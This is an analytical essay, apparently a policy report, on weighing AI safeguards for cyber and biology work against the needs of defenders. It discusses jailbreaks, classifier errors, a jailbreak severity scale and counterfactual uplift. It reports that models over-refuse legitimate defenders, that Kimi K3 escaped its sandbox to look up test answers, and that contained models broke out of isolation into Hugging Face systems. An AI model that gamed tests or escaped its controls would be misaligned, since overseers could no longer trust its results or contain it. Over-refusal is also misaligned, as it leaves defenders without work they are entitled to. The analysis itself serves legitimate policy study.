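# How Restrictive AI Safety Measures Should Be When They Conflict with Security Work

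## Why safety restrictions and security work conflict

Companies that develop large AI models limit what those models will do in a few areas where misuse could cause serious harm, chiefly computer hacking and dangerous biology. They aim these limits at attackers, but the limits also hinder people who protect software, power grids and public health, because they often need the same knowledge as attackers.

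*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question "How does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism is the part of a malicious program that keeps it running after the infected machine restarts. A hospital technician who found the program on a server might ask the question to learn what to delete. A thief who obtained the same program might ask it to reuse the technique. The model receives the same words from both, and a correct answer helps them both.

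The technician could add an explanation, but the thief could type the same one. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned in training to treat claims of authority as a warning sign, because people trying to trick a model often make them. If so, an honest explanation may count against the technician.

### Dual use

Knowledge or a tool is dual use when it is useful for both protection and harm, as nearly everything in computer security is. Defenders look for the same flaws in a program that attackers do, but to repair them rather than to break in. Security teams write a "proof of concept", a short piece of code showing that a flaw is real, to understand the flaw and protect against it, but an intruder can use the same code as a guide for an attack.

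Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accepts that every security capability is dual use, but it sorts requests by whether defenders or attackers gain more from an answer. It counts analyzing malware to learn how it works as benign and prohibits improving or debugging it. These activities are closely related, because the explanation of how malware persists on a computer that a technician needs to remove it is also what a thief needs before modifying it.

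The same conflict arises in biology. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug whose developers began by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

### How developers restrict a model

A safeguard is any measure that limits what a model will do or who may use it. Developers use several at once because each kind has different weaknesses.

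In the oldest type of restriction, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests, such as a request to steal someone's login details. "Refusal" here covers both an open "no" and an answer too vague for the technician to act on, though the vague answer is harder to notice.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. The developer can adjust it without retraining the main model. Some systems stop after a block, while others use fallback, which means sending the blocked request to a less capable model. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, requests that set off the classifiers went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers all users, including the many who never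 ask about security, so it gives little idea of how often security teams encounter fallback.

Access rules restrict users rather than requests. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations with some of those safeguards lifted. Two people can therefore send the same question to the same model and get different treatment based on who they are, which can't be determined from the question alone.

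The last kind is monitoring, in which the developer looks through past use for signs of abuse. It can catch an attacker who splits a job into many small requests that each look harmless. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, treat this splitting as a basic limit of any method that examines requests one at a time. But monitoring may take effect only after the model has answered, and it requires the developer to keep records. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

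### Two ways to be wrong

A safeguard can make two kinds of errors. It can block a legitimate request (a false positive), as when the hospital technician gets no answer, or allow a harmful one (a false negative), as when the thief gets an answer. Some false negatives are plain mistakes, while others come from a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

A safeguard that responds to how a request sounds will block defenders who use alarming words and miss attackers who avoid them. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests to collect stored passwords and then erase the logs. The requests differed only in their introductory wording, yet all three models refused one version and carried out the other.

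With a given classifier, a developer can let fewer harmful requests through by blocking more harmless ones, or the reverse. Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. A better classifier can ease the trade-off. After Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, it reported far fewer blocks on everyday health questions, while dangerous requests still generally triggered the classifier.

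Even a good classifier can block far more legitimate security questions than harmful ones, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose that attackers send 100 out of 100,000 security questions, and the classifier blocks 99% of the attackers' questions and 5% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful questions and 4,995 legitimate ones, or about fifty defenders' questions for every attacker's.

Those numbers alone are not enough to call the classifier bad, because some errors do more harm than others. Judging it also requires an estimate of the harm each error does. Linder and colleagues point out that the benefits of helping defenders add up across many people, while a small share of attacks does most of the damage. Frustrating five thousand programmers may be justified if it stops one attack on a power grid, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from another model in a minute.

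### Who has a legitimate need

The conflict is clearest for defenders, the people and organizations authorized to protect a system, from a hospital's IT staff to a company that writes operating systems. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, says that banks and other critical infrastructure should use the best AI to scan their own systems. Much defensive work also looks like an attack. Organizations hire red teams to test their systems by breaking in, with permission, using the same methods a criminal would. Anthropic acknowledges that this is ordinary professional work but still aims to block most of it for the general public, reasoning that only the context (who is doing it, and with whose permission) separates it from crime.

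People who develop vaccines and treatments have a comparable claim, and some of them have to plan for deliberate outbreaks. US intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Anyone preparing a defense against such a program has to study the agents it might use. Yet Anthropic cites the same assessment as a reason to restrict biology more tightly, since those states might also want a model's help.

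Armed forces and intelligence services are harder to classify because they defend their own networks but also break into other countries' systems with their government's authority. A request for a working attack can therefore be lawful without being defensive, and the developer has to decide whether it is willing to supply one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a long-running fight between the Trump administration and Anthropic over what the company's models may do, in offense as well as defense. These services publish little about what they need from a commercial model, so outsiders have much less evidence for judging the military case than the civilian one.

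### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Models were refusing defenders' requests well before 2026, including the 2024 models that Campbell and colleagues studied. By 2026, models could do more to help both attackers and defenders.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described as its most capable model for cybersecurity so far, and opened an accompanying pilot program. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm had long created friction for people working in good faith. The program was intended to reduce that friction by checking users' identities.

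Anthropic followed on April 7 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its strong security, that let an attacker remotely crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of companies and software maintainers through a program called Project Glasswing and said it did not plan a general release.

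Developers have reasons to overstate what their own models can do, so outside measurements matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on finding and exploiting weaknesses in small test systems, and rates each task by how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's estimates of how quickly the length of task that the best models can complete with 80% reliability is doubling. The estimate was every eight months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both beat the faster trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted a cap on how much text the model could process.

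The test tasks are self-contained, and the simulated company networks that AISI also used had no active defenses, so the results do not show that a model could break into a well-guarded bank. But they do show expert-level skill at a large part of the work, and that skill was no longer limited to Mythos Preview and its small group of partners.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to approved partners on June 9. Three days later, the US government placed both under export controls after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

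### The main positions

One view is that developers should hold back the strongest models until safeguards improve. Anthropic took this view in April, when it made a wider release of Mythos-level models conditional on better ways to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. The argument rests on the company's estimate that defending the world's software might take years, while the models could advance substantially within months. The Trump administration took a stricter line in June, when an official told Axios that any model at the Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could make sure its own national security systems were ready.

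Others want wide release, so that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organized an open letter against the June order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) lists Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal and the computer scientist Paul Vixie among the signers. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the letter had nearly 150 signers within days. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could already do what had alarmed the government, so the order deprived defenders of a tool but did little to restrict anyone else.

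In their letter, the signers called Fable 5's safeguards "so aggressive as to be the source of humor" among security professionals (quoted in Defense One, 2026). But they asked the government to restore an arrangement that gave the public a heavily restricted model and gave only approved partners the stronger one. Stamos himself stressed to Axios that users could not hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and tell it to find every security bug.

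The remaining position is tiered access, in which the developer gives groups of users different capabilities or safeguards depending on how thoroughly it has vetted them. OpenAI's February program takes this approach. Anthropic has moved toward it too, and on October 6, 2026, it opened an expanded program with three levels for security professionals. Researchers call the broader strategy differential access, in which developers shape access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. The practical difficulty with tiered access is that someone has to vet the users, and a small hospital may find it harder to qualify than a large software company.

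Anthropic's course through the year suggests that these positions are not fixed and that much of the disagreement is over facts. If attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere, Stamos has the stronger argument about Fable 5. Otherwise, a few months of restriction may prevent a lot of damage, provided that defenders use the time.

A developer or government setting limits therefore has to estimate how much a restriction denies attackers and how much access helps defenders, then measure how much legitimate work the current limits block. It needs this information before it can decide which requests to block for the general public and which vetted users should face fewer restrictions. It then has to consider who has authority over these decisions, since a government may overrule the developer. It also has to repeat this reasoning for biology, where failing to block a single dangerous request could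 do far more harm, before testing the whole policy against stated criteria.

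## Estimating how much restrictions deny to attackers

The benefit of a restriction is the harm it prevents, meaning harm that attackers would have done with the model and cannot do without it. Nobody can observe this directly, so a developer has to estimate how much the model adds to an attacker's ability, and then how much of that the attacker could get some other way. People who favor tight limits tend to focus on the first estimate, while their critics tend to focus on the second.

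### The case for tight restriction

Uplift is what a model adds to a person's ability beyond the tools they already have. The greatest worry is uplift for people with little skill, who presumably far outnumber the experts and whose ignorance has so far kept them from doing much damage.

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, tested this for AISI in a trial with 157 novices and technically trained people (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). All of them attempted hacking exercises, and half could use leading chatbots of 2025. The results were mostly reassuring. Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack, and almost nobody finished the harder exercises with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points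 for novices and 5 for technical participants. The novices gained most on the opening questions, so the chatbots may have helped them start an attack more than finish it.

Four weeks after that reassuring result, in June 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of Claude Code on the same exercises. Claude Code is an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. Using models that anyone could buy in April, it solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human mainly dealt with processes that hung. A novice's own skill matters much less with an agent than with a chatbot, because the agent does the work instead of advising the novice on how to do it. The exercises had no defenders watching for intruders, so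 they show what a novice can now do to a neglected system rather than to a guarded one.

Agents also let a small group attack many targets at once. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects AI models to hacking tools and runs an intrusion with little human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some attackers using it gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found one Chinese group had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

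Another argument for restriction is that a developer can later loosen limits that prove too strict, but it can't take back an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. The argument is weaker against wide access to a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw access, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June. Even then, nobody can recall an attack program that the model has already written.

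A developer can also see misuse, ban attackers and learn from what they tried only while they use its service. This is a reason to keep a dangerous model on the developer's servers, but also a reason not to refuse so much that attackers switch to models they run privately. The security researcher Joshua Saxe considers private use the larger danger. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents on an open-weight model, where no company can see them.

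### What investigators have recorded

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, matching each user's activity to a standard catalog of attack techniques. About 560 users (67%) had Claude help write malware, and almost 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Most users, then, wanted help preparing an attack. The few who used Claude inside a victim's network had the highest risk scores.

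The share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify and acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their score also measures how worrying a case is rather than how much damage followed. It adds up the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so someone who wrote working malware but never used it can still score well above zero. The change in what users asked for is somewhat firmer evidence. Requests connected with mapping a victim's accounts rose by 8.9%, while requests to develop attack tools fell by 12%.

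One case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, received the maximum score of 100. The attackers set up Claude Code to carry out successive stages of the intrusion itself and compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. The attackers differed in how they linked the steps together, which a safeguard that checks one request at a time would have trouble detecting.

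Other companies have published individual cases. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites Google's May 2026 report on criminals who were preparing a mass attack through a previously unknown software flaw. Google judged with high confidence that AI had helped them develop the attack code. RUSI noted in September that most documented misuse had involved closed models, which only their developers can run. But those developers are also the ones in a position to notice and report misuse, so closed models would be overrepresented in published cases whichever models attackers preferred.

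The FBI drew on different evidence, from ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. Chinese models were the most common there, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models. The Bureau attributed their popularity to their balance of ability and cost, and to the absence of visible guardrails when users described the work as security testing. Attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions and gained access to more than 2,250 other organizations by compromising customers of a backup service. LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting from December, also reports intrusions into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Department of Agriculture. Officials increasingly suspect that China-linked hackers using ARTEX were responsible,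 but the agencies have not confirmed this.

None of these records establishes how many of the attacks would have failed without AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* summarizes it, found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in their operations. It reported uncertainty about whether this had made attacks more numerous or more severe overall, because causation is hard to prove. The ARTEX intrusions add victims to the record but don't settle the question, because some of the same groups might have broken in by hand, but more slowly.

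### The counterfactual test

A restriction prevents only what the attacker cannot get elsewhere. Suppose that an extortion group could break into ten companies a month with a restricted model, eight with the best model it can otherwise obtain, and three with no AI at all. It is tempting to credit the restriction with seven break-ins, the difference between ten and three. The right figure is two:

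harm prevented = harm with the restricted model − harm with the best alternative

If the alternative improves until the group can manage ten break-ins with it too, the restriction prevents none, even though the restricted model is as dangerous as before. If no alternative exists, the restriction does prevent seven. The result of the test therefore varies by capability and kind of attacker, and changes over time.

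An attacker whom one model refuses has three other routes: another company's model, an open-weight model, or a jailbreak of the restricted one.

#### Another company's model

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the capabilities attackers could get in the spring of 2026 depended as much on OpenAI's safeguards as on Anthropic's. ARTEX makes it easy to switch models because it has none of its own and works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and several others. Attackers can also use a company's model at someone else's expense. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's threat researchers recorded a campaign in which attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

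One company's restrictions deny attackers little if a rival offers an equally capable model with fewer restrictions. They deny more when all frontier companies have similar restrictions, and an attacker's best alternative is then usually an open-weight model.

#### Open-weight models

Several groups estimate that open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber ability by about four to seven months. UK AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models that were four months older on short, specific tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, the lag was nearly seven months, although AISI considers that comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also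 found that the model's cyber ability was level with that of a four-month-old Claude model.

Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. CAISI again estimated a lag of about four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, put it somewhat higher. Lyptus Research's spring estimate of 5.7 months, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, falls between the two.

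These figures are averages over many tasks, and the lag depends heavily on the task. GLM-5.3 showed no lag on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. It scored 84.5% and beat Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Building a working attack is harder than finding a flaw, and another Chinese open-weight model did much worse at it, judging by the title of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

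*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports an unusually direct comparison of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, based on Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. Mythos Preview produced a complete attack in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50. Less than five months separated the two models.

GLM-5.3's safeguards add little to that delay. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that simple methods got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that contrast, but the nonprofit SaferAI found much the same with the earlier GLM-5.2, which refused none of its offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight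 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

AISI estimated in February that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months would amount to 0.85 to 1.5 doublings, so an attacker confined to open-weight models could complete tasks between about a third and just over half as long as those the best closed models can handle. That is a real handicap, though a much smaller one than having no AI. Progress comes in jumps, so the handicap is larger just after a model like Mythos Preview appears and shrinks when an open-weight model catches up.

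#### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak, such as the one Amazon's researchers reported for Fable 5, reduces what the restriction prevents even if it works only part of the time. If the extortion group could get the restricted model's full help with half of its break-ins, the restriction would prevent about one break-in a month instead of two. But a jailbreak that yields only what the group could get from GLM-5.3 would give it nothing new, even if the transcript looked alarming.

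### Scoring a jailbreak against what attackers already have

Anthropic used this reasoning in a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published in summer 2026 so that developers and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms. The scale has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below it.

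An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain, or uplift, is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the scanners, public attack tools and other models already available. Breadth is the number of different targets and types of attack on which the same technique works. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a running attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of the technique. A method that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, and one that took months of specialist work may get zero.

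The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional band. Reviewers may raise the band, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if the method is public and works every time.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have rated as serious. If someone did the same today, the attacker would gain nothing because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the score would be zero.

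A developer's safeguards therefore lose value even if no one breaks them. A jailbreak that unlocked Mythos-level attack writing would have scored high on capability gain in April 2026, but should score lower now that GLM-5.3 is out.

The scale underrates help to the least skilled attackers. Its measure of capability gain depends on whether the output helps experts "and not only novices", so a jailbreak that lets a beginner do what any professional can already do would score low. Yet RAND set out to measure this kind of uplift. A free tool may still be unusable for someone who doesn't know how to install it, so the "best alternative" in the counterfactual test has to be the best one that a particular attacker would manage to use. For a beginner, this may be much worse than the best one available. Agents are narrowing that gap by doing much of the difficult work themselves.

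### Whether delay and added cost are worth having

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) took the counterfactual argument to its conclusion, claiming that open-weight models had closed the gap and there was little point in arguing over who should have Mythos. That claim was premature, since measurements from July show that GLM-5.2 was still months behind, and a model comparable to Mythos Preview arrived only in August. Supporters of restriction reply that the policy was meant to gain those months. Fasano and colleagues write that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

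The reply is a good one for the most advanced capabilities. In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects open-weight models of comparable ability during 2027. Until then, effective safeguards on the Astra models would deny attackers a capability they cannot get by downloading a model.

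However, defenders lose part of this head start when they publish a fix, because attackers can see from the fix where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model produced an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who loaded a web page.

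The argument that restrictions cost attackers money is weaker than the argument that they delay them. UK AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker who switches to GLM-5.2 after Claude refuses may save money. Refusals do slow people down. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. That might discourage a curious beginner, but it would hardly deter a gang seeking a ransom.

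ARTEX is a harder problem for the reply. The attackers whom the FBI studied mostly chose cheap models, although more capable ones would have worked with the same program, and they still got into banks and backup systems. Many real targets evidently do not require frontier ability. Restricting the best model does not delay attacks on those targets, however far open models lag behind closed ones. The case for delay holds for well-protected targets and for flaws that only the strongest models can find, but not for the ordinary malware writing that makes up most of what Anthropic recorded, since attackers can get that from models already in circulation.

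### How an estimate goes wrong

Benchmark scores do not directly measure real-world harm. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, but this does not show that a model could break into every company's network for that price. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A criminal would also have to avoid detection and turn the access into money. Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organization. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, because many have weaker security than the simulation.

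Scores can also misstate a model's ability. During a test of its defensive skills, Kimi K3 found a gap in its supposedly isolated environment and looked up the reference answers online, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. A small computing budget has the opposite effect and makes a model look less capable than it is. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours when it was allowed two million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it was allowed ten million. A developer that tests its own model with a large budget and a rival open-weight model with a small one will overstate how much its restriction denies attackers.

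Estimates also go out of date quickly. A policymaker relying on RAND's May results would have concluded that AI barely helps unskilled attackers, but agents already on sale in April could complete the exercises that had defeated RAND's participants. Haigh advises organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably obsolete. Because open-weight models are four to seven months behind, an estimate of what a restriction denies attackers should include a date, and analysts should repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out.

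## Estimating how much access gives to defenders

Giving defenders a model prevents harm only if it leads to fixes or other protection that they would not have managed in time without it. The counterfactual test therefore applies to them too. A bank gains nothing from finding a flaw with a restricted model if it could have found the same flaw with one already on sale. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone writes a fix and the people who run the software install it, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of the benefit.

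### The case for access

A company can give an AI agent its source code, settings and internal documents, while an attacker usually has to probe the running system from outside. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* lists this access as one of defenders' two structural advantages. The other is that they can use frontier models before attackers get comparable open-weight ones. OpenAI used both advantages in a security sprint on its own systems. More than 250 people took part, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Defenders of open-source software don't have the first advantage, because anyone can read the code.

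One repair can also protect many people. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an attack that would let someone convincingly fake a bank's website. The developers' patch protects every device that installs it, while an attacker still has to exploit each victim separately.

Supporters of access add that attackers will get similar tools anyway. If attackers get them while defenders are still waiting for permission, there will be an offensive overhang, meaning attackers have a capability that defenders haven't been able to use on their own systems. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* goes furthest, arguing that as many defenders as possible should have access even if some malicious users get in too. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports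 that some security researchers already see an overhang. They complain that limits on OpenAI's general tier for defenders leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

The strength of this argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Once they catch up, a restriction may slow only the people who comply with it.

#### Training agents to attack

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) ask for more than access to existing models. They argue that security has long depended on a shortage of skilled attackers, who had to choose between attacking a few valuable targets and making crude attacks on many. Agents remove that limit because they can try thousands of neglected systems at little extra cost, so an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. Refusals and filters do not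 stop an attacker who controls an open-weight model.

They argue that tools that only detect flaws are not enough, because a list of flaws does not show which ones an attacker could use, or how. They propose tests that cover every stage of an attack, agents trained in simulated networks where success is easy to check, and strict control over the results. The attacking agents would stay inside isolated, audited environments. Developers would use what the agents learned to train separate models that can only detect and repair flaws, and would release those models.

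Some people who receive flaw reports support the reasoning about detection. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done", because an engineer can verify it immediately. Writing exploits is among the abilities that safeguards most often target, so if a model is allowed to find flaws but not to prove them, people must still do the slowest part of the checking.

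The proposal for containment looks less secure after OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in 2026. Models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Zhuo and colleagues wrote in February, before this happened, and their plan would need stronger isolation than OpenAI, a leading developer, had in place. The plan also gives little support to people who want attack-capable models on general release, since it would keep those models contained.

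### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the main public test of what early access achieves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the partners that received Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries in June, including power, water and healthcare providers.

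#### Partners' own software

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were that serious. Anthropic did not report the total number of serious flaws the partners had fixed, so the number found is weak evidence of how much safer anyone became.

Mozilla's experience is more informative. It found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is close to the comparison the counterfactual test requires, because the same organization searched much the same program with the new model and with one that was already available. But Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, which would make the newer model look better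 than it was.

Some benefits do not depend on patches. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped staff detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

#### Open-source software

Anthropic has published much more about its own scans of open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gave these counts on its public dashboard for November 2. They cover findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, at every severity.

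| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, so not all the reported findings are among the confirmed ones. About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. In June, Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cited figures from the same dashboard of 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%. Repairs had therefore sped up, but the number of unpatched reported flaws had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

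The security writer Bruce Schneier objected early on that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since published more, but outsiders still cannot reconcile its numbers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, while the company's dashboard showed 629.

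Garrity, whose company sells information about software flaws, compares those 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a staggering failure. That is too harsh, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Measured against the 5,087 reports, the fixed share is still low, at 4% by Garrity's count and 12% by Anthropic's.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic's work had uncovered, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be true, but successful defense would produce the same figure, because attackers have little to exploit when users patch a flaw in time.

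#### How many of the findings are real

The firms' 94.2% confirmation rate is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes flaws someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the affected code (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Claude also rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

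Maintainers' experience varies a lot. By November, the team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. It decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Arapov said the reports OpenSSL received, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner and judged that 85 were fit to report, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was invalid.

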